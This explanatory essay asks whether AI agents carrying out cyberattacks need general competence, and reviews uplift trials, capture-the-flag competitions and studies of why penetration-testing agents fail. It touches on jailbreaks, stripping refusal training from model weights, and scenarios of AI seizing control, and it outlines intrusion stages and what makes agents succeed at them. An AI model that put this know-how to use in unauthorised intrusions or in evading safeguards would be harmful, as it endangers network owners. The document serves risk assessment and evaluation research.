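# Autonomous cyberattacks and the return of general competence in arguments about AI misuse

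## Two arguments about dangerous AI, and which of them needs general intelligence

An autonomous cyberattack is an intrusion in which an AI system chooses and carries out the steps with little or no human help. An intrusion means gaining and using unauthorised access to a computer system, for example by breaking into a company's network and copying its files. The AI system in such an attack is an *agent*, an AI model that takes actions through software tools, sees the results and chooses its next action. For example, an agent might run a program on somebody's network, read the error message and try something else. A chatbot that only explains how a piece of malicious software works is not acting as an agent.

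Autonomous cyberattacks bear on an older disagreement about how capable an AI system must be before it is dangerous. One view is that the system must be able to do most of what people can do, and must use those abilities to pursue its own aims. Another is that a single dangerous skill is enough, because someone will supply the aim. The arguments for these two views share almost no premises.

### The general-intelligence argument

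*General intelligence* is competence across most of the tasks people can do, including tasks for which nobody prepared the system. A machine that had it would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out at length the fear that such a machine could escape human direction. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, rebuilt the case for an era in which developers train AI systems instead of programming them by hand. Ngo's version has four premises:

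1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. The development of such systems would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of all four coming true without a concerted effort to prevent it. Ngo calls this the "second species" argument. It holds that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, so machines that were better at those things and did not want to obey could leave humanity as the second most powerful species on Earth.

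The argument works only if the intelligence is general. Taking control from people who resist would require technology, money, persuasion and organisation, and a system that was very good at one of these but bad at the others would not succeed. Even the strongest chess program poses no such threat. Ngo therefore states the first premise in the conclusion as a claim about "generalisable cognitive skills", which a system can apply to whatever tasks it encounters.

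Ngo was most confident of the first premise, that very intelligent, very general AI will arrive, followed by the fourth and then the third. Ngo was least confident of the second, that this AI will have large goals of its own. Each premise was judged on the assumption that the ones before it were true. Many people who reject the argument would find the second premise more plausible than the first, or would reject the first outright.

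### The uplift argument

A *misuse argument* holds that AI is dangerous because people will use it to do deliberate harm. Ngo mentions this concern, with weapons development as the example, and sets it apart from the second species argument as a separate source of risk that would remain even if that argument failed. The usual form of it runs as follows:

1. Some kinds of grave harm are out of most people's reach mainly because those people lack a scarce skill.
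2. Some of them would do the harm if they had the skill.
3. An AI model can supply it.
4. Safeguards will not stop all of those people from getting it from the model.

It follows that more people will manage to do grave harm than would have managed it otherwise.

Holden Karnofsky gave a careful version of this argument in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The primer is about if-then commitments, which are promises to have particular protections in place if an AI model turns out to have a particular ability. Karnofsky's worked example is a model that can advise a malicious actor on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Someone with the right experience could make certain weapons like these on a fairly modest budget, without especially hard-to-get materials. Everyone else is protected because few people have the expertise, and even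 fewer also want to use it. A model that could stand in for a human expert would give any determined user an adviser, so more people would have both the ability and the desire to make such a weapon.

Karnofsky gives two reasons for the premise about safeguards. First, developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. Second, anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can undo the refusal training altogether. A developer may publish the weights, or someone may steal them.

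Two of this argument's premises are weaker than they look. The first depends on how societies are organized. Karnofsky notes that tight control of key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might keep a weapon out of reach of someone with excellent advice. The third assumes that advice is enough, but an expert may know how to do something and still fail to talk a beginner through it remotely. In 2024, researchers were still testing whether remote guidance could work even when a human expert gave it.

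The relevant measure is *uplift*, which is how much an AI raises a person's chance of achieving a task above what it was with the tools they already had.

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the AI}) - P(\text{success with existing tools only})$$

Suppose 200 people would attempt some harmful project, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 percent to 11 percent just by answering questions. The uplift is ten percentage points, and the expected number of successes goes from 2 to 22.

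Karnofsky describes the ideal experiment for measuring this. One group of determined, reasonably talented novices gets basic equipment, the usual public sources and the model, a control group gets the same without the model, and the experimenter counts how many in each group succeed. Nobody could run it as described, because success would mean releasing a real weapon. In Karnofsky's example, a model crosses the danger threshold by giving a malicious actor a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. That threshold applies to the actor's total chance with the model rather than to the increase over their chance without it. The two measures are nearly equal for a novice who would almost certainly fail alone, but they can differ widely for a trained specialist, who might have had more than a 10 percent chance without the model.

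### What the uplift argument drops, and why

The uplift argument relies on none of Ngo's four premises. The model can be far less intelligent than people. It needs no goals, and any goals it has need not conflict with anyone's. A perfectly obedient model would be the worst case, since it would help whoever asked. Nobody loses control of the future to a machine, because a person is in charge throughout. However, the uplift argument does rely on claims about human malice and the strength of safeguards, which the second species argument does not require.

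People who worry about AI had good reasons to want an argument that doesn't depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shakeel Hashim states them most directly in *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* (November 2025), published in Transformer, which covers the politics of advanced AI. People disagree about what would count as AGI and how anyone would know it had arrived, so critics can dismiss the worry on the grounds that the field cannot define AGI. Even with an agreed definition, AGI is a high bar and can seem far enough off to ignore. Hashim complains that many people then tune out of the whole discussion, as though every catastrophic risk from AI depended on AGI.

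Even people who share the worry about dangerous AI have trouble defining intelligence. In a comment on Ngo's report, a reader pointed out that Ngo had misquoted the standard definition, by the researcher Shane Legg. Legg had defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, while Ngo wrote that it was the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. Ngo answered that the rewording was deliberate and meant nearly the same thing. The two then debated whether to define intelligence by results or by the mental processes that produce them. They came close to agreeing that a definition based on processes would be more useful, but neither had one.

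Sceptics have made the same point from outside. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel thinks most of the classic arguments rely on toy thought experiments and on fuzzy, abstract concepts such as general intelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, and propose treating it as a technology like electricity and the internet. Their position directly challenges the second species argument but not the uplift argument, because normal technologies can hurt people too.

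Karnofsky's motive was a little different. He does not object to the idea of AGI in the primer. He favours conditional promises because they let people act together even when they disagree sharply about when dangerous abilities will appear. People who expect an ability soon will expect protections soon, while people who think it will never arrive will expect to run some tests and do little else. For this to work, both sides must be able to recognise the ability when they see it. A tester can at least try to check whether a model can walk a novice through making a particular weapon, but not whether it is generally intelligent.

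### The competence that the person brings

The uplift argument leaves out the work of keeping a difficult project going. Karnofsky's malicious actor probably has a college education, has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and lacks deep expertise in the field. Over those six months, somebody has to decide what to do first, order the equipment, notice when a step has failed, work out what to ask about it, and change the plan when a supplier says no. In Karnofsky's example, the person does all of that, and the model provides the knowledge the person lacks.

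Those abilities make up *general agentic competence*, the ability to plan over many steps, recover from errors and adapt to unfamiliar settings, whatever the subject matter. It is narrower than general intelligence. A system with general intelligence would need it, because many of the tasks people do are long and go wrong partway through. But a system could have it and still know no medicine or law, and so fall short of general intelligence, which requires competence at most of what people do.

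On this reading, the uplift argument always assumed general competence in the user. Nobody thought to list this as a premise because ordinary adults have a good deal of it. The division of labour between user and model is not perfectly clean. Karnofsky suggests testing a model by showing it a photograph of a participant's half-finished work and asking what has gone wrong, and a model that passes is doing more than reciting a textbook. Still, the person notices that there is a problem, takes the photograph and acts on the answer.

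### The claim about cyberattacks

Hashim accepts that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on AGI, but lists other harms that do not. An expert with bad intentions could use a model with powerful biology abilities to develop a new bioweapon. A model could also help non-experts build a dirty bomb. Hashim writes that nobody needs a general intelligence "to carry out damaging cyber attacks at scale".

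A person does the work in the two weapons examples, but the cyber example doesn't specify whether a person or an AI agent does it. If people carry out the attacks, using AI to find flaws in software or write convincing messages, the claim is the uplift argument applied to computers, and it is hard to dispute. If an AI agent carries them out, the person may do little more than name a target, leaving the agent to plan the attack and recover from errors. Uplift is still defined in that case, but it measures nearly everything the agent can do rather than how much a piece of missing knowledge helps a competent human.

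Hashim's general argument that narrow systems are dangerous is based on the jaggedness of AI progress. Models far outdo people at some things and lag well behind them at others, so the first large harms may come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. This argument covers unattended intrusions only if breaking into computer systems is a single area, as chess is, and it might be. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI systems have met several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected the tasks to need. The claim that intrusion must take general competence is therefore a kind of prediction that has failed before.

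But a chess program plays the same game on the same board every time, while networks differ from one another. Legg's definition of intelligence, which a reader quoted to Ngo, is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If generality is largely that ability, an agent that could work its way through one unfamiliar network after another would already be fairly general, whether or not anyone called it AGI.

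*Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*, the Transformer weekly newsletter that listed Hashim's article, also reported an announcement by the AI developer Anthropic that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent in semi-autonomous attacks. This made it a practical question whether an AI that carries out an intrusion by itself needs general agentic competence or only skill at attacking computers. If it needs general competence, the misuse argument may now rest on a premise about general capability that it was supposed to do without.

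## What uplift studies measure, and what happened when agents took the same tests

Researchers usually measure uplift with a version of Karnofsky's ideal experiment in which they replace the weapon with a safer task and randomly choose who gets the model. If 12 of 80 people succeed with the model and 4 of 80 succeed with ordinary tools alone, the estimated uplift is 15 percent minus 5 percent, or ten percentage points.

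Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that harmful uplift should become a core measure of AI safety. Many safety tests end once a model produces something dangerous, and rarely check whether a person could use it or could have got as far with a web search. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the success rates rather than subtract them, which gives a ratio of 3 in the example above.

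Which model looks worse can depend on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. A model that lifts success from 1 to 6 percent has a larger ratio than one that lifts it from 40 to 60 percent, but a smaller difference. The difference is the better guide to how many extra successes to expect from a given number of attempts. The ratio helps identify models that open a task to people who could hardly do it before, and it becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning sign, but it can occur by chance quite easily. With 80 people in each group, one success with the model and none without it is enough to produce an infinite ratio.

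### What the subtraction removes

People in both groups of such a trial bring the general competence that the uplift argument assumes. Random assignment spreads this competence about evenly between the groups, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. The trial is therefore a fair test of whether a model supplies missing knowledge, but it doesn't test whether the model could have done the planning and error correction itself.

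Suppose one model knows a great deal about a task but loses track after a few steps, while another could finish the task unaided if allowed to operate a computer. Participants who can only chat with the models might succeed equally often with either, so the measured uplift would be the same. But the second model would be far more useful to someone with no patience or skill.

Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want every uplift study to include the AI working alone, alongside people working alone and people working with the AI. Without that condition, an experimenter cannot distinguish a participant who worked with the model from one who merely passed its output along. They also define a second ratio, for synergy, which compares the pair with whichever partner does better alone:

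$$S = \frac{\text{performance of person with AI}}{\max(\text{performance of person alone},\ \text{performance of AI alone})}$$

A value below 1 means that the stronger partner would have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed existing studies of harmful uplift, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found small samples and missing control conditions.

### Biology at the bench and on the screen

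*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked independently on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got objectives but no protocols, and had to work out a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and try again when a step failed. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to both the internet and the leading models of the day, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

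Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The estimated uplift is about minus 1.4 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

This is weak evidence that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed with the internet and 40.4 percent with a model. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. A fivefold increase falls outside the interval, and Vaccaro and colleagues use that size as their example of the smallest effect such trials should be large enough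 to detect.

Models looked more helpful on partial progress, with participants who had them ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that having a model multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Part of the difficulty seems to have been knowing what to ask the models and when to distrust their answers. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and novices may not know enough to notice. On the cell culture task, people who used the models more did no better than people who used them less. Both study groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their result to models with added tools, such as software that automates laboratory work.

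Other laboratory work has suggested larger effects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* covers a report by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as non-experts with the internet alone. Writing a protocol depends more on knowledge than carrying it out does, but AISI also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

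Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a study without laboratory work. Their 57 participants answered biology questions and did computing tasks on a screen, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models slightly more than tripled novices' accuracy, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. (The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.) On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet and 27.7 percent with models, while experts without models scored 22.2 percent.

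Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, which most trials don't do, and the models often scored higher than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2 percent alone, while novices using models scored 25.3 percent. Adding a person roughly halved the score, a synergy ratio of about 0.5. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the models scored 60.5 percent alone and novices using models scored 42.2 percent. The novices could use the internet and compare several models, while the models working alone answered from a single prompt.

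This did not happen on every test. On a test about human pathogens, assisted novices and the average model alone both scored about 41 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, assisted novices scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. But a few participants had found some of those exam questions posted online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that test early.

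They partly attribute the usual pattern to novices trusting the models too little. More than four in five novices tried to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred more tended to score better. Checking can hurt a novice's results if the novice knows less than the model.

The results of the bench trial and the screen study are therefore more compatible than they appear from the headline numbers. When the task is to answer a question, a model can do it alone, and involving a person mostly makes the result worse. A model cannot handle a pipette, so in the bench trial a person had to turn each answer into weeks of lab work. Cyber tasks lack this physical barrier because an attacker does everything in a network through a computer, which an agent can operate.

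### RAND's trial with people

AISI commissioned a comparable cybersecurity trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 participants, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. An attack chain is the series of steps in an intrusion, each depending on the ones before it. Half of the participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had none.

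Most of the uplift estimates were statistically insignificant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though these differences too could be due to chance.

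AI helped novices most on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which is spread over all the tasks. The AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, and they did much of the rest themselves. *Script Kiddie Uplift* had a similar result. In 101 attempts at eight cyber tasks, 38 novices got nearly one step further on average when they had code written by a model. Hong and colleagues' participants had also got further, but they did not finish more often.

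Help at the start of an attack adds few completed attacks because the later steps remain as hard as before. If an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50 percent chance of getting through each, the novice completes about 3 percent of attempts ($0.5^5$). If a model raises the chance to 80 percent on the first two steps only, completion rises to 8 percent ($0.8^2 \times 0.5^3$). If it raises the chance to 80 percent on all five, completion rises to about 33 percent ($0.8^5$). A trial could easily miss a rise from 3 to 8 percent but would probably detect a rise to 33 percent.

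### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then repeated the same challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code is a scaffold, ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and a fixed way of working. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran it with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and the human operators did little beyond working around hung processes. In the earlier trial, people with chatbots had eight hours, and almost none of them completed the harder challenges.

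Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out complex attack tasks that in 2025 were out of reach for novices and fairly technical users. They add that installation may still daunt some people, though chatbots can help them install it.

The models, the interface and the human's role all changed between the trial and the retest, and any of them might account for much of the gap. The comparison therefore can't show that agentic competence made the difference, even though people failed when they had to plan, persist and correct mistakes themselves, and the agent succeeded when it did nearly all of that.

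### Other explanations for the gap

The newer models might simply have known more. A participant chatting with Opus 4.6 might have done far better than one chatting with Opus 4.1, but RAND's retest had no participants chatting with Opus 4.6. AISI has since found that changing the model can make a large difference on its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a cyber range, a simulated network on which a whole attack chain can be attempted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run. A move from a chatbot to an agent cannot explain that jump, because no person was helping. However, the later models may have improved in agentic competence itself.

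Half of the people with AI access in the trial had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of that half, or about one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals must have slowed them down, but they cannot explain most of the failures, because nearly everyone failed the harder chains and half of the people with AI never had a refusal. Refusals may also depend on how people ask, since *Script Kiddie Uplift* found that models rarely refused when requests came one step at a time.

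The retest was also flawed because at least one run started with an advantage that no participant had. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. They treat this as a finding about real attacks, since an agent might exploit a system that someone else had broken into and nobody had fully repaired.

The retest compares an agent's results with those of earlier human participants, and its claim about novices is an inference from how little the prompts contained. The inference is reasonable, but a novice might describe the goal badly, fail to notice a hung process or give up. Other evidence is mixed on how much this matters. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, with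 120 teams that used agentic AI and 958 that didn't. Experienced teams gained a good deal from agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. These are the company's own figures, and teams that enter with an agent may differ in other ways from teams that don't.

People also still contribute in everyday use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. RAND's challenges set the goal in advance, so they needed less from the person than ordinary work does.

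The targets in both studies were undefended, which mainly limits what either study can predict about real networks. Because this was true of both studies, it does not by itself explain why the agent did better than the people. It might still have favoured the agent, which can try many things quickly and suffers no penalty for a noisy failure when nobody is watching. Sperisen and colleagues accept the limit on prediction and want future tests to include defenders who detect an attack and respond.

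The two RAND studies are good evidence that by spring 2026 a person needed to contribute very little to solve these particular challenges, but they are weaker evidence about why.

### A competition that held the models fixed

A better test of the inference would give people and agents the same models. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, came close at a 24-hour university contest with 17 newly written capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking exercises that a player solves by finding a hidden piece of text. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and could use three Claude models through a chat assistant. The researchers also ran each of the three models in four scaffolds and had every combination attempt the same challenges alone.

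The best agent scored 4,900 out of a possible 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost under $100 in model use. The people in the study had access to the same models, so a better model cannot explain why most teams scored lower.

Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting and missing context were often the bottleneck, ahead of the model's reasoning. Before the contest, most participants had expected to work by trial and error and to check the AI's code before running it. Under time pressure, they tended to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". The median participant reported the result of a suggested command within 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1 percent of suggestions. The challenge writer read some of the chat logs and thought these players were serving as an interface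 between the AI and the computer. Participants with more experience of using AI succeeded in 62 percent of their tasks, compared with 27 percent for those with less.

The agents' own results varied greatly with both model and scaffold. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each combination solved.

| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security assistant | 12 | 10 | 3 |
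| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Sonnet 4.5 scored from 3 to 12 depending on the scaffold, and scores with the best scaffold varied over the same range depending on the model. Agents needed both a strong model and a good scaffold to score well.

The scaffolds that did well let the model plan further ahead, install tools as needed and run commands directly. The NYU and Cybench agents were designed for capture-the-flag challenges, but they limited the model to a fixed set of tools, so it could not adapt when a challenge needed something else. This supports the agentic reading of RAND's results, though the model has to be strong enough to use the extra freedom.

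The proprietary assistant still did better with human help. Its developers went back to the five challenges it had failed and stepped in occasionally. In one case the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a display its environment lacked. A person told it to examine the program without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and prompted it to look at more of the code. With such help the agent solved two more challenges and reached 5,700 points, enough for first place. This pairing scored between 1 and 1.16 on the synergy measure, because the top human team must have finished between 4,900 and 5,700. The helpers were experts who already knew which challenges the agent had failed, so we can learn little from this result about what a novice would add.

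The comparison between agents and people is also imperfect. Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge. Fewer than half of the competitors were in the study, so the researchers recorded AI use for only some of the people on the human scoreboard. Nobody randomly assigned competitors to work with a chatbot or an agent.

Self-selection also affects the larger competition described in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026). Teams could steer a model by hand, build an autonomous agent, or combine the two. Agents and combined approaches completed more of the challenges that needed repeated testing and tool use, where one would expect agentic competence to matter. But the organisers gave bonus credit for autonomy, which may have attracted the stronger teams. They also required full logs from every team, because one cannot tell from a correct final answer whether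 the model or the person was responsible for it.

### What a cleaner experiment would vary

A cleaner version of RAND's comparison would use one model throughout and change only what the model is allowed to do and what the person has to do. It would need at least four groups.

| Group | Who plans and corrects errors | Who runs the commands |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with ordinary tools | Novice | Novice |
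| Novices with the model as a chatbot | Novice, with advice | Novice |
| Novices with the model as an agent | Novice and model | Model |
| The agent alone, with a fixed prompt | Model | Model |

Write $P$ for the success rate of a group. The uplift that an agent gives to novices then splits into two parts:

$$P_{\text{agent}} - P_{\text{tools}} = (P_{\text{chatbot}} - P_{\text{tools}}) + (P_{\text{agent}} - P_{\text{chatbot}})$$

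RAND's trial measured the first bracket, the value of advice, with the models of 2025. The second bracket is the value of letting the model act. RAND's retest used newer models and came close to measuring the success of an agent alone, which is neither bracket. Comparing novices who have an agent with the agent alone would show what the novices add, and the biology results suggest their contribution could be negative.

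Even the second bracket combines two differences, because an agent makes its own decisions and also saves a person from copying commands back and forth. A fifth group could separate these. Its members would type exactly what the chatbot told them to, paste back whatever appeared on the screen, and decide nothing. If they did as well as the agent, the chatbot would already have had the competence to finish the job, and the ordinary chatbot users' own decisions would have held them back. Some of Tang and colleagues' players already worked almost like this, but they started with poor descriptions of the problem.

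The experimenter would also have to either enable or disable refusals for everyone, give each attempt a fresh copy of the target, and repeat the agent's runs often enough to estimate a success rate, since a single solved challenge shows only that success is possible. Running the whole experiment with both an older and a newer model would then separate progress in the models from the effect of letting them act.

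The groups with human participants take the most time. RAND's trial took about five months, and the models it tested were no longer the newest when it was published. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression that predicts uplift from a model's scores on public benchmarks, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worrying. Such a regression is fitted to trials in which people chatted with models. Its predictions could be badly wrong once people hand the task over to a model, since the same benchmark score would then go with a very different result.

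The targets should vary too. AISI's Zero Energy range, which GPT-6 Astra solved, had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges, and its designers had not planted a route in. The models found their own way in without human help, though AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards. This makes it harder to dismiss agents' successes as a product of easy targets. If defenders watched the network and responded to failed attempts, an agent could no longer rely on trying things until one worked.

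## What an unattended intrusion demands: planning, recovery and adaptation

An intrusion usually starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out which machines and services the target exposes. The attacker then needs a way in, such as a flaw in a website or a stolen password. The first machine compromised is rarely the one the attacker wants, so the attacker explores the network, collects passwords, gains higher privileges and moves from machine to machine until they reach it. The final stage depends on the aim. A spy copies files, while an extortionist may lock them and demand payment. Throughout, the attacker may have to avoid notice and keep a way back in if a machine restarts.

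A password found on a web server in the first hour of an intrusion may open a database in the tenth. The attacker can't plan every step in advance, because they learn the network's layout only by moving through it. Security firms go through the same stages with the owner's permission when they do penetration testing, and much of what researchers know about AI agents that carry out attacks comes from efforts to automate this testing.

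An agent that does all this without a person needs the three abilities that make up general agentic competence.

| Ability | What the agent has to go on | What it must do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The goal and everything found so far | Choose what to try next, and decide when to stop looking around and act | Commits to one route too early, explores without end, or forgets a useful finding |
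| Recovery | The result of an action, often an unclear error | Notice that a step failed, work out why, and repair it or back out | Repeats the same action, or builds on a step that never worked |
| Adaptation | A system unlike the ones it knows | Guess how the system works, test the guess, and change methods | Applies a familiar method that doesn't fit, or never looks in the unfamiliar place |

Planning, recovery and adaptation overlap in practice. If a login system rejects a stolen password, the agent has to recover. It also has to adapt if that kind of login system is new to it, and plan again if it gives up on the password.

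### The arithmetic of a long chain

Recovery matters because small failure rates compound. Suppose an attack chain has $n$ steps and the agent completes each on the first try with probability $p$. If any failure ends the attack, the chain succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 95 percent per step, a 32-step chain succeeds only 19 percent of the time.

Now suppose the agent repairs a fraction $r$ of its failures. Its effective success rate per step becomes

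$$q = p + (1 - p)\,r$$

and the whole chain succeeds with probability $q^n$. An agent that repairs four failures in five has an effective rate of $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.99$, and it completes the chain 72 percent of the time.

| First-try success per step | Failures repaired | Effective rate per step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | 95% | 19% |
| 95% | 4 in 5 | 99% | 72% |
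| 80% | none | 80% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 19 in 20 | 99% | 72% |

The agent in the last row makes many more mistakes at each step than the agent in the second row, but it finishes as often because it almost always notices and repairs them. In this calculation, skill at recovery can make up for mediocre hacking.

Thirty-two is the number of steps in The Last Ones, a cyber range in which an agent tries to take over a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the whole chain would take people about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the Anthropic model of that name became the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A later checkpoint (a saved version from further along in a model's development) finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according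 to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

If every step were equally hard, a 30 percent completion rate would correspond to an effective success rate of 96.3 percent per step, and a 60 percent completion rate to 98.4 percent. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the completion rate. Someone who saw only the completion rate might mistake this small gain in reliability for a new ability.

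But the steps are probably not equally hard. Under the formula, if an agent finishes 30 percent of its runs, its failed runs should average about 12 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, which implies that its seven failed runs averaged about 18. Ten runs is a small sample, but this looks more like a chain with a few difficult later steps than one with a constant risk of failure.

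Assuming that steps are independent and equally likely to succeed can make the estimate for a whole chain too high or too low. If 31 steps of a 32-step chain always work and one works 20 percent of the time, the average success rate per step is 97.5 percent. The formula then predicts that the chain succeeds 44 percent of the time, when it actually succeeds 20 percent of the time. If an agent never fails on half of all networks and succeeds at 90 percent of steps on the other half, its average is 95 percent per step. The formula predicts that it completes 19 percent of 32-step chains, but it would complete about 52 percent because all its failures occur on the same half of the networks.

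Whether a retry succeeds depends on why the first attempt failed. A second attempt fixes a mistyped command but doesn't help an agent that misunderstands the network's layout. An undetected mistake can also spoil several later steps. But a real network may offer more than one route to the same machine, in which case a failed step delays the attack without ending it.

### Where agents lose track

Early systems left much of the planning and recovery to a person. PentestGPT, built around the language models of 2023, suggested the next step to a human operator. Those models could process only a little text at once, so PentestGPT summarised earlier work and kept a written tree of tasks. The model could introduce errors into this tree as it worked.

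In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to PentestGPT and its successors to find out what still went wrong. Of 28 candidate systems, 10 met their criteria, and they tested five with several language models. Two researchers then read the records of 200 failed attempts and classified each failure.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
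|---|---|
| Missing tool or malformed command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot something found earlier | 18% |
| Committed to one route too early | 16% |
| Explored badly, for instance by gathering information without acting on it | 12% |
| Completed stages but failed to join them into a chain | 12% |

The top two rows, 42 percent of the total, are failures that better tools and instructions can fix. When Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the missing documentation, its success on a set of web challenges rose from 27 to 38 percent. The other 58 percent are failures of planning and keeping track. In these, the agent had used the right tools successfully earlier in the same attempt.

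Planning accounted for a larger share of failures on longer tasks. On web challenges of one to three steps, better tooling would have resolved 68 percent of failures. On a five-machine network that required five to ten steps in sequence, 79 percent of failures were planning failures. Short hacking tests therefore mostly measure whether an agent has the knowledge and tools, and they can miss the weakness in planning that would stop a real intrusion.

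Deng and colleagues attribute the planning failures to the agents' inability to judge how hard a route was while pursuing it, as an experienced human tester can. The agents might keep working on a route that needed 30 more steps when another needed only three. The models did show some of this ability in a small pilot. Their estimates of the remaining steps were off by about four on average, but they ranked routes from shorter to longer fairly well.

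The researchers therefore built a system that made the agent rate each route by the likely number of remaining steps, the strength of the evidence, past failures and how full the model's working memory was. A separate store kept the facts the agent had found. Planning failures fell from 58 to 27 percent, while tool failures did not change. The system took over four of the five machines on the test network, and no older system had taken over more than two.

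Deng and colleagues also argue that better models alone will not remove these planning failures. Their evidence was reasonable at the time. Replacing GPT-4o with the much stronger GPT-5 raised the best result on the five-machine network only from one machine to two, and the older systems still managed no more than two with the models of early 2026.

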